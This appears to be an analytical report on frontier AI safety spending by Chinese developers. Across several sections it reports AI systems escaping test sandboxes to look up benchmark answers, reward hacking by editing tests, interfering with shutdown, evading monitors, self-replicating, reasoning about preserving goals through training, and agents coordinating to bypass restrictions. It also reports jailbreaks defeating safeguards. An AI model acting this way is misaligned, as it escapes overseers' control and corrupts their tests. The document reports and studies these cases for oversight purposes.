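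Writing the 81-page document may not have cost much. If five people spent two months on it, at the $500,000 a year per researcher assumed earlier, it would have cost about $420,000. The testing behind it could have cost much more, because an outside evaluator needs access to the model, computing power to run it and company engineers to answer questions. Tencent also risked the evaluator finding something embarrassing, which it could have avoided by doing all the testing itself.

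Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). This may have had only a limited effect, since Moonshot's K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after a similar step.

Tencent's tone had been different in August, when it presented a preview of Hy4 and advertised that the model had taken part in its own development. It said the model had proposed approaches, run experiments and helped to optimise training methods, data strategies and evaluation frameworks. The company called this "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop", and said that the model's work on its own inference system (the software that runs it for users) had raised throughput by 31.8%.

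Researchers think recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, is one of the main ways humans could lose control of AI. Tencent presented it as a selling point. Tencent's claim also strengthens the case for outside testing, because a developer's own results deserve less trust if its model helped design the evaluation methods, even when the model only worked on tests of ordinary performance.

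DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, according to Thorbecke, who doesn't name the assessor. Most of the other measures deal with misuse rather than loss of control. The assessment probably cost very little compared with the $12 billion DeepSeek is raising, because a few specialists can test a model for signs of deception or resistance to shutdown within weeks.

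One such assessment doesn't cover much. DeepSeek had also released V4.1-Flash by October, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about another with different training. DeepSeek would spend more if it repeated the assessment for every important model, as its new risk policy seems to require before it publishes weights.

### Reward hacking as safety work

DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks. For example, a coding model rewarded when its program passes tests might edit the tests instead of fixing the program. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools).

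The habit of looking for shortcuts matters for loss of control because it may lead an agent to cross boundaries its operators set. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

Like repairing faulty training tasks, though, this work also improves the product. Moonshot's launch post lists a shared platform for checking the quality of training environments among the improvements that made extra computing power yield "stable, predictable returns", and presents these checks purely as engineering. DeepSeek's work may well make its agents safer, but the company would have done much of it anyway to improve its product.

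### Slower releases, closed models and a new department

Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Thorbecke. Concordia AI reported the staged release on 10 September, before Moonshot and Tencent made their announcements.

An open-weight developer that delays releasing its weights may lose users to rivals. The delay can also be profitable, because until the weights are public, anyone who wants the model has to use Zhipu's own service, and no other host can undercut its price. A purely commercial company might delay a release by a few weeks for that reason alone.

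Evidence about the reviews would help distinguish the two motives. A release delayed to fix a problem found in review would show that Zhipu put safety ahead of its schedule. If every stage went ahead on a preset schedule regardless of the findings, the staging was closer to marketing. The strongest evidence of a safety motive would be Zhipu withholding weights it had planned to publish.

Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. Keeping a model closed has safety benefits, since Alibaba can still add safeguards or withdraw it after launch. But Alibaba also sells access to models through its cloud business, and giving away the best one would undercut those sales. Keeping it closed probably brings in money, and Alibaba could have done so for that reason alone.

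The guardrails could be a better sign of investment, if they block help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and not just politically sensitive answers.

ByteDance's data and safety department looks least like new frontier safety work, despite its high rank in the company. TechNode reports that it grew out of a global data team set up in 2023. The department finds and cleans data for ByteDance's models, generates synthetic data, sets standards and evaluates quality. Most of this is ordinary model development. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, so its safety work may lean towards content.

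ByteDance's data department could still become important for frontier safety. Moonshot and Tencent both reduced risk by changing what went into training, and this department might do the same at ByteDance. If it began removing material on dangerous pathogens, for example, some of its staff time would count as frontier safety investment. So far there is better evidence of new investment at the Seed lab's separate Alignment & Preparedness team.

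### Telling investment from publicity

One way to sort these cases is to compare each company with an imaginary one that has the same models, customers and legal duties but no concern about severe harm. Anything the imaginary company would also have done is ordinary business or compliance. Any extra staff time, computing power and money the real company spent is voluntary frontier safety investment. Lost performance and delays don't count towards the total, but they are good evidence that the company meant what it said.

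| Measure | What it cost beyond ordinary business | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot removes hacking data | Staff time, computing power and 9.5 points on its own test | New spending |
| Tencent limits cyber data and publishes outside tests | Staff time, perhaps some ability, and the risk of a bad result | New spending, amount unknown |
| Tencent writes an 81-page system card | A few months of staff time | Cheap disclosure |
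| DeepSeek commissions a loss-of-control assessment | A fee and some staff time | New spending, probably small |
| DeepSeek reduces reward hacking | Little, because better agents sell | Mostly commercial |
| Zhipu reviews GLM-5.3 and stages its weights | The reviews, and perhaps some lost users | Part spending, part commercial |
| Alibaba adds guardrails | Depends on the harms they target | Unclear |
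| Alibaba keeps its best model closed | Probably nothing | Commercial |
| ByteDance forms a data and safety department | Little that is new | Mostly relabelling |

A sceptic could go further and attribute nearly everything in the table to publicity. Moonshot's announcement produced headlines about a company curbing its model's hacking skills, when the model was far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot also designed the test, ran it and chose which results to publish. Franzen reported that the launch attracted allegations about paid influencers, which is another reason not to take the company's marketing on trust.

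A company interested only in publicity would probably not have given up measurable ability, because it could have written a long policy and left the model alone. Moonshot also published the 90.5% and 33.3% scores, which let critics see how little removing the hacking data achieved. If it had wanted only publicity, it would probably have announced the removal and left out the scores.

But this reply depends on a figure that only Moonshot can check. Outsiders can test whether the released model solves about 81% of similar tasks, but Moonshot didn't release the version that supposedly solved 90.5%. An outside evaluator with access to both versions could confirm in a few days that Moonshot gave up that performance, and a company that wanted credit for doing so would have good reason to provide the access.

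Compliance is a more plausible motive than publicity for some of the work. About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have wanted to stay well within the new rules. But it probably wasn't reacting to the published proposal, because it had to remove the data before or during training, and a week isn't long enough to retrain and test a model of this size. Either it already knew roughly what the rules would be or it had other reasons for removing the data.

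Money a company spends on safety to satisfy a regulator can still protect people, and it belongs in the national total if it targets severe harm. The company's motive matters more for predicting whether the spending will last. A company that acts out of concern may keep spending after officials lose interest, while one that acts only to comply will probably do the minimum and stop when the rules allow.

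Repeated testing would settle some of these doubts. The first Chinese system card with outside tests made the news, but such tests will no longer be newsworthy by the fourth. If Tencent pays for equally thorough tests of its next two models when few journalists are covering them, publicity would be a poor explanation for why it does so.

### Did stronger models prompt the work?

Moonshot offers the best evidence that Chinese developers took more precautions as their models improved. In July its model was well behind the leading American models at hacking, and its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations. By October extra training had nearly tripled the score on Moonshot's own test for the version of the model with no data removed. Before publishing the weights, the company removed training data that it had previously left in.

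Even here, other things changed during the same three months. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 escaped from its sandbox in August, so the company had several reasons to want a reputation for caution. The timing across the industry also casts doubt on better models as the cause. Models had been improving steadily for years, yet the visible safety measures all came within about four months. Steady improvement could explain that timing if several companies' models reached a dangerous level together, but a shared outside pressure would explain it just as well.

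Moonshot's rule gives some idea of how its safety work might respond to further progress. The company says it doesn't want its open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's policy also sets its requirements by comparing each new model with rival models.

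Under rules like these, the amount of safety work required depends on how far Chinese models trail the best closed models. If Moonshot's next model were twice as good at hacking but the closed models had improved just as much, Moonshot would not have to remove more of that ability. If it caught up with the closed models, it would have to remove much more or keep the weights private.

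## Are the risks of Chinese models rising faster than the safeguards?

On misuse, Chinese models have become much better at tasks that could help an attacker. Their refusals and filters have improved too, but anyone who downloads the weights can get round most of that protection. On loss of control, some of the relevant abilities have grown while safety has hardly improved. It is less clear that either trend makes companies spend more on safety, partly because Chinese developers can copy safety methods from the American companies ahead of them.

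### How Concordia scores risk

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which launched with a report on the third quarter of 2025, covers models from 15 developers worldwide and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for how well it does at dangerous or closely related tasks, such as hacking exercises. It also gets a safety score for how reliably it refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks. For loss of control, the safety score measures how honest the model is instead. Concordia combines the scores into a risk index that rises with capability and falls with safety.

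As a simplified illustration, suppose capability and safety are each scored from 0 to 100, and risk equals capability multiplied by the percentage by which safety falls short of 100. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 60 | 16 |
| New model, same safety | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| New model, better safety | 60 | 70 | 18 |
| New model, safeguards stripped out | 60 | 0 | 60 |

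The developer with the better safeguards could truthfully advertise the improvement, but its risk index would still be an eighth higher than before. To keep the index at 16, it would need to raise its safety score to about 73. The last row matters for open-weight models because an index that gives full credit for safeguards will understate the risk from people who remove them.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of its first report, shows that the highest risk index reached by any model rose 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control in the year to autumn 2025. These figures track the worst model so far, so they cannot fall, and they can rise even while some developers improve. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early in the three misuse areas and then declined, while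 the biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. The GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout.

Concordia also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. When safety stays the same, risk in the simplified index grows as fast as capability. When Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families, both American, consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

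In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July. In August, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The severalfold rise is much larger than the earlier increases of 17% to 50% over a whole year, but ratios are a poor guide when a tester moves to harder tests, because models start near zero on them. A model that goes from 5 points to 20 has quadrupled its score but still fails most of the tasks. If version 2.0 changed the tests or how Concordia combines them, that may explain some of the rise. The threshold crossings are more useful than ratios for forecasting, because a developer can write a rule that requires extra work at a particular score.

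### Misuse safeguards improve until somebody attacks them

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it covers two versions of the same model. It compares version 0813 with its predecessor, 0424, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia found that safety improved substantially from 0424 to 0813, which are less than four months apart if the labels are dates.

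The newer model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines in some biology tests, and it could help with practical problems such as failed laboratory experiments.

When Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 compared with ordinary requests. External guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

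DeepSeek paid for this test, which is a reason for caution. But the fee didn't depend on the results, and Concordia AI says DeepSeek could not revise or veto them. Several of the published findings are unfavorable to DeepSeek, so these terms seem to have protected the test's independence.

Other testers found the same weakness. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle when attacked with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. In August, researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026). If all open-weight models have this weakness, it is not specific to Chinese companies, though they make many of the strongest such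 models.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives a harsher verdict, reporting an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models on capability but far behind on safety. This is a fair description of what a user of the weights can do, but a less fair measure of how much care the developer took. Closed models normally come with filters and account monitoring that a downloaded model lacks, so the comparison partly measures how the companies chose to release their models.

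Concordia's results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro partly separate the two effects. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Without them, it broke safety rules much more often. So DeepSeek's investment made its own service safer but improved the safety of the model it gives away much less.

Even well-meaning users may undo some of that smaller improvement. Customers often fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Concordia AI and Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training during fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes might, without noticing, make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The original developer can release a repaired version, but users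 don't have to install it.

### The building blocks of loss of control

Researchers can't safely wait for a real loss of control to measure it, so they test models for properties that would make one possible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, lists several properties that might each be harmless alone, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help, its tendency to resist shutdown, seek power or deceive people, and its awareness of what situation it is in.

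Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine them in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. They tested 13 models, ten of them Chinese and open-weight: five sizes of Qwen, two DeepSeek models, and one each from MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot.

The researchers divided loss of control into three factors. Misaligned motive is a model's tendency to pursue goals its operators did not intend. Harm-enabling capability covers working independently, hacking, and knowledge relevant to weapons. Monitoring evasion is the ability to act without an overseer noticing. They scored each factor with a set of tasks, 29 in all, and multiplied the three scores.

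Because the scores for motive, capability and evasion are multiplied, a low score on one holds down the total. Suppose two models both score 0.6 for motive and 0.8 for capability, but one scores 0.2 for evasion and the other 0.6. Their totals are 0.096 and 0.288, so the second is three times as risky although it is no more capable. Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two American models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The two had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

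To check the score, the team wrote 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful goal, such as secretly undermining a rival AI agent. A model failed if it achieved the goal and a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, did not detect this. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

That figure is uncertain. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and the five Qwen models are closely related. The simulated cases also combine the same kinds of behaviour that the score measures, so some agreement was likely. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score explained about a third of the variation. The score is useful for ranking models but a weak guide to what a given model will do in a given situation.

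In the team's tests, Qwen models showed stronger misaligned motives with reasoning mode on than off. This fits Concordia's finding that reasoning made models more capable but no safer, and suggests that developers can't count on smarter models to behave better on their own. The team also reduced failures by training models on the weaknesses it had identified, without much loss of general performance. If that works outside simulations, loss-of-control safety may be stagnating because companies have put little effort into it, not because the problem is too hard.

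All ten Chinese models in that study are at least a generation older than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Newer Qwen models have already shown one of the more worrying abilities, self-replication. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Qwen models broke into a vulnerable server and set up working copies of themselves, and the copies then did the same to new targets. Success rates rose from near zero to substantial levels between model generations. Concordia found that DeepSeek's August model had only a limited ability to replicate itself, but the tests probably differed in difficulty, so the two results don't show that Qwen is more dangerous.

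In October 2026, the British safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would affect future models. This reasoning seemed aimed at protecting goals the model inferred its developers wanted, but Apollo pointed out that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that behaves well in training to avoid being changed would be very hard to correct, and its good test scores would be little evidence that it is safe.

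Test scores are already somewhat unreliable. Concordia found that DeepSeek's model often recognised that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown test that produced the 40% and 12% figures. The model might have behaved better because of this, or it might have treated the shutdown as a game and behaved worse, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%.

The framework by Concordia and Zhipu deliberately leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Yet in the same month Concordia published the DeepSeek results, in which the model interfered with its shutdown more than three times as often without the guardrails. One test on one model is not substantial evidence, but it is some reason to include the subject. The omission matters because Zhipu may use the framework to decide what work to do.

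### Official tests look at other things

Chinese institutions have their own tests and thresholds. The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia sets "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. A model in the green zone, below the yellow line, needs only routine monitoring. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone development or deployment should stop. In its first tests under the framework, the laboratory put every model in the green or yellow zone.

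Such zones could link capability directly to investment, because a developer whose model crossed a yellow line would have to do more safety work. But the framework is voluntary, so a developer has this obligation only if it has adopted the lines as its own policy.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has more influence with companies. In July 2025 it published tests of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's and two of DeepSeek's. It rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

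The tests covered the security of coding models, so they don't show that 11 of 15 Chinese models posed a serious danger. A model could do badly for reasons that have little to do with weapons or loss of control. The tests also gave companies little incentive to improve, because CAICT kept most of the results anonymous. A company that knows its customers will never see its rating has less reason to spend money on improving it.

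CAICT and the finance company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found a problem specific to reasoning models. 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also found that attacks designed to draw out bad answers raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%, meaning the rate tripled. This finding is relevant to misuse, but how relevant depends on what CAICT counted as harmful.

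In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, adding a frontier safety category that covers deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and the first results dealt with AI agents on phones and other devices. Those agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out malicious tasks. The new category is progress, but CAICT, one of China's most prominent state testers, has yet to publish much on the risks discussed here.

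Officials pay more attention to misuse than to loss of control, which may help explain why safeguards have improved for misuse but not for loss of control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, ranks misuse among the most pressing risks because it already causes harm. It places loss of control in a category of catastrophic risks that call for "forward-looking assessment" because their triggers remain poorly understood. A company following those priorities would fix its refusals and filters this year and study loss of control later.

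### How far behind are Chinese models?

How far Chinese models trail American ones affects how soon Chinese developers face each danger. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) described earlier estimates that the gap was six to 12 months, including an American government assessment in April that put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a popular ranking of text models, which suggested a much smaller gap.

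More recent estimates depend on what one measures. Using general benchmarks, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability.

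The difference may arise because a complete cyberattack requires many consecutive steps. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests narrow hacking skills separately from the ability to carry out a full attack on a simulated network. A model could nearly match its rivals at finding flaws and still fail partway through an attack. This seems roughly true of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which can exploit flaws but not complete an attack on a live target.

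Both estimates compare Chinese models with publicly released American ones. The leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best research is larger than three months.

A cyber gap of six or seven months leaves Moonshot a margin of three or four months under its three-month rule. If that gap narrowed to three months, the same as the gap in general ability, the company would have no margin.

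### Why stronger models might bring more investment

The simplest way for capability to raise safety spending, as Moonshot's position illustrates, is for a model to cross a threshold beyond which the developer's own rules require more work. This is plausible for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have published such rules, but there is still little evidence that it has happened. Moonshot took more care as its model got better at hacking, but Concordia's tests placed DeepSeek's August model below the best open-weight model in every area tested. DeepSeek's policy requires only an ordinary safety assessment for such a model, however much it has improved since the last version.

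Absolute thresholds would make capability matter more. For instance, if a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have to add them even if ten stronger models were already available. The framework by Concordia and Zhipu moves in this direction by adopting the Shanghai red and yellow lines. It also says that developers of open-weight models should act at lower levels of capability than closed developers, since they can't add protection after release. Zhipu helped write the framework, so its next few releases will show whether it is willing to follow it.

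Governments could also respond to the shrinking gap by imposing rules. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as GLM-5.2 and similar models caught up. Any safety spending the rules required would still ultimately result from stronger models, though the companies might not have chosen it.

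Agents are another source of risk because their mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's bad answer. An agent might, for example, send a customer's files to a stranger. In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China, and within weeks the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security had all issued warnings or guidance. The main standards committee, TC260, drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February, before most of these warnings.

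This is good evidence that more capable products attract official attention. It is weaker evidence about frontier safety investment, because the warnings mostly concerned stolen data, malicious add-ons and hidden instructions on web pages. Some work on these problems also helps prevent loss of control. For example, limiting what an agent can access protects against both thieves and a misbehaving model. But a company could make its agent quite secure against thieves without testing whether it would resist shutdown.

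Customers are likely to push in the same direction. A bank that buys an agent wants it to follow instructions, protect confidential information and avoid unauthorized changes to accounts. It might pay more for a model with less reward hacking. It has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help strangers make chemical weapons, because most of the harm would fall on other people. CAICT issues certificates to companies that take part in its tests, which suggests that safety certificates have some market value. There isn't comparable evidence that Chinese customers are asking for tests of severe misuse or loss of control, so customer demand will probably fund reliability and security, with some benefit to frontier safety.

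Finally, developers who see a model hide its mistakes or break out of a test may be alarmed enough to spend more on safety, even if no rule or customer requires it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. In a lecture published in March, the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Yaqin said the threat from AI misuse in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium.

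Others in the industry feel less urgency. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, his remarks suggest why developers might be slow to become cautious. If they think severe risks begin at a level they haven't reached, better models will at first make them want to catch up.

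### The advantages of following

Low safety investment in China does not always mean weak protection, because a developer that is a few months behind can save money by reusing published safety research. Suppose it takes an American company 20 researcher-years to invent and publish a test for deception, and a Chinese company two researcher-years to adapt and run it. The Chinese company would learn roughly as much about its own model with a tenth of the work.

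Chinese researchers borrow heavily from others. Huang and colleagues took most of their 29 tasks from existing benchmarks and used an American model as the monitor. Concordia and Zhipu drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and an international agreement on research priorities reached in Singapore. In turn, researchers around the world use Chinese open-weight models to study safety.

But much of what American companies have learned about misuse, such as how to spot and ban suspicious accounts, doesn't help a developer that publishes its weights. That developer needs safeguards that still work after other people modify the model, and the Waterloo results suggest that nobody has a reliable way to build them. Chinese companies would have to pay for more of this research themselves, or stop releasing the weights of their most dangerous models.

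Developers behind the frontier can also see a danger in someone else's model first. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. China's Ministry of State Security used the case to warn the public, in an article translated by Sinocism. The incident did Chinese developers no harm, and it gave them several months to prepare before their own models were likely to be as capable. It also allowed them to think of the problem as American. The ministry added that the investigators had to use a Chinese open-source model to analyse the attack, because the American ones couldn't handle the malicious code.

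Those months of warning help only if developers have enough safety staff to use them. A company with five safety specialists may need most of a three-month lag just to reproduce a new test and run it on its next model, leaving little time to fix what it finds. The same team could probably do both with an eight-month lag. As Chinese models catch up, developers will have to expand their safety teams or release models before those teams have finished testing and fixing them. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's release rules give them some reason to hire. That reason is weaker for loss of control, because Moonshot's rule covers only hacking, the framework Zhipu helped to write omits loss of control, and the safety scores were already stagnating when the gap was wider.

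## Do AI incidents lead to more safety work in China?

AI incidents in 2026 led Chinese officials to issue warnings, sometimes within days, and a national safety framework included one group of these incidents. It is much harder to show that any incident led a company or the state to spend more on frontier safety. An AI incident here means an event where an AI system causes or nearly causes harm outside a controlled test, or goes beyond the test's limits.

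### Why nobody has a good count

Most incident counts come from news reports. The OECD's monitor gathers these reports automatically, while the AI Incident Database uses reports that the public submits and editors check. Both rely heavily on English-language coverage, so they can easily miss incidents mentioned only in a Chinese local paper or a WeChat post. Stanford's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents worldwide in 2024, 56% more than the year before, but there is no reliable figure for China.

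The OECD's monitor also logs "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) covers a June speech in which Premier Li Qiang said humanity could lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation, and OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) covers a trade policy under discussion. Neither event had hurt anyone. By contrast, OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Campaigns Harm Chinese Companies* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to mass-produce defamatory articles about Xiaomi, Huawei and others, until police shut more than 8,000 accounts. A simple count of entries includes both kinds of event, so China's total rises when its leaders talk more about AI risk.

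Chinese companies' silence, however, lowers the incident count. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* quotes Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund, as saying that AI safety issues "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China". Chinese developers seldom publish even routine safety results, so outsiders would probably hear of few incidents even if there were many.

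A company may not know about its own incidents until it looks for them. After OpenAI admitted in July that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which its models had reached real organisations' systems, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Two of the organisations hadn't noticed.

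That is about one incident for every 47,000 transcripts. At the same rate, a Chinese developer that ran 10,000 such tests would have roughly an 80% chance of having no incidents. A developer that had an incident but never checked its transcripts would also report none.

Anthropic's review also raised the number of known incidents, though the models behaved no differently. If 100 incidents happen every year, and people find 5% of them one year and 20% the next, the number of known incidents rises from five to 20. People who read the headlines would think AI had become four times as dangerous.

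The total also depends on what one counts. Between 21 July and 7 August, news reports described six cases of models breaking out of tests, three from Anthropic and one from each of three other companies. In a separate set of tests on seven models, the British AI Security Institute catalogued 19 actions that went beyond the limits it had set, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). A database that counted actions would have recorded many more incidents than one that counted cases, and most of them would have come from one model in one set of tests.

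### What companies have to report

China's reporting rules could eventually give officials a better count of incidents than the public has. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, central government bodies within two hours, and most other network operators within four. A full report is due within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

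These deadlines are strict, but the regulator designed the measures for hacks, leaks and outages. To reach the lowest reportable level, an incident must meet a threshold such as a leak of a million people's personal data or direct losses of 5 million yuan. An agent that escaped its test environment and looked up the answers online would fall far below these thresholds. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data in its three cases, so similar cases at a Chinese company would probably not be reportable either.

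TC260, the standards committee, wrote guidelines specifically for AI emergencies in September 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they cover harmful or illegal content, data security failures, and cyberattacks on AI systems. Companies grade an incident on four levels according to the importance of the service or data, the business loss, and the social harm. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data one level down.

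The guidelines call for a response team, regular drills and live monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. When something goes wrong, the company is supposed to contain the problem, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model, and then notify regulators if the incident is significant. It is also supposed to audit the incident afterwards.

Concordia found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines, and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse. If a model shares hacking techniques, that counts as a content problem. An agent's escape has no obvious category, so the developer would have to describe it as a cyberattack by its own model.

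Some of the preparation would still help. A team that has practised shutting down a service after a data leak could use the same procedure on a misbehaving agent. But a company could follow the guidelines in full without testing whether its agents try to escape.

The missing category matters because China relies heavily on reporting. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, whose interview ChinAI recommended, said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Researchers are unlikely to report an event promptly if nobody has told them it is reportable.

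### The incidents that Chinese officials discussed

The best-documented incidents inside China involved agents. After the warnings about OpenClaw early in the year, China's cybersecurity emergency team found malicious "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reported in June that these skills tricked users into running crypto-mining software and exposed sensitive data. People caused this harm by using the agents as tools.

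In July China's industry ministry used its vulnerability database to accuse Anthropic of leaving a "security backdoor" in its coding agent, Claude Code. The alleged backdoor could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent, according to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Alibaba had already told employees it would ban the tool. The dispute concerned data and a foreign supplier, and had little bearing on severe misuse or loss of control.

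The incidents closest to loss of control happened abroad. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. The magazine Beijing Review explained in *Who's watching the machines?* (2026) that OpenAI's models were trying to get the solution to the test they had escaped from. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, and Meta confirmed a similar one in early August.

Human mistakes played a large part. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner left the connection on. The models treated real companies as part of the exercise.

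Moonshot's Kimi K3 joined the list on 7 August. Enterprise DNA's *Kimi K3 Escapes Safety Sandbox*, a vendor's summary of a Bloomberg report, attributes the escape to a network misconfiguration that let the model send traffic out. According to the summary, the escape happened in a British-run test environment and an American security firm found it, so the only well-known escape by a Chinese model was discovered by foreigners.

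In May, a group of OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki while carrying out test tasks. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages, swapping test answers and tips for getting round restrictions. When administrators deleted pages, the agents made backups and told one another where to move. China's Ministry of State Security described the incident in a public warning on 17 September, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

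AI-assisted cyberattacks also became more common that autumn. The ministry's head, Chen Yixin, had warned of them in mid-September, but he pointed to what models could do and cited no attack. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. The first AI risk he listed was a political one, that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours.

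### What China did next

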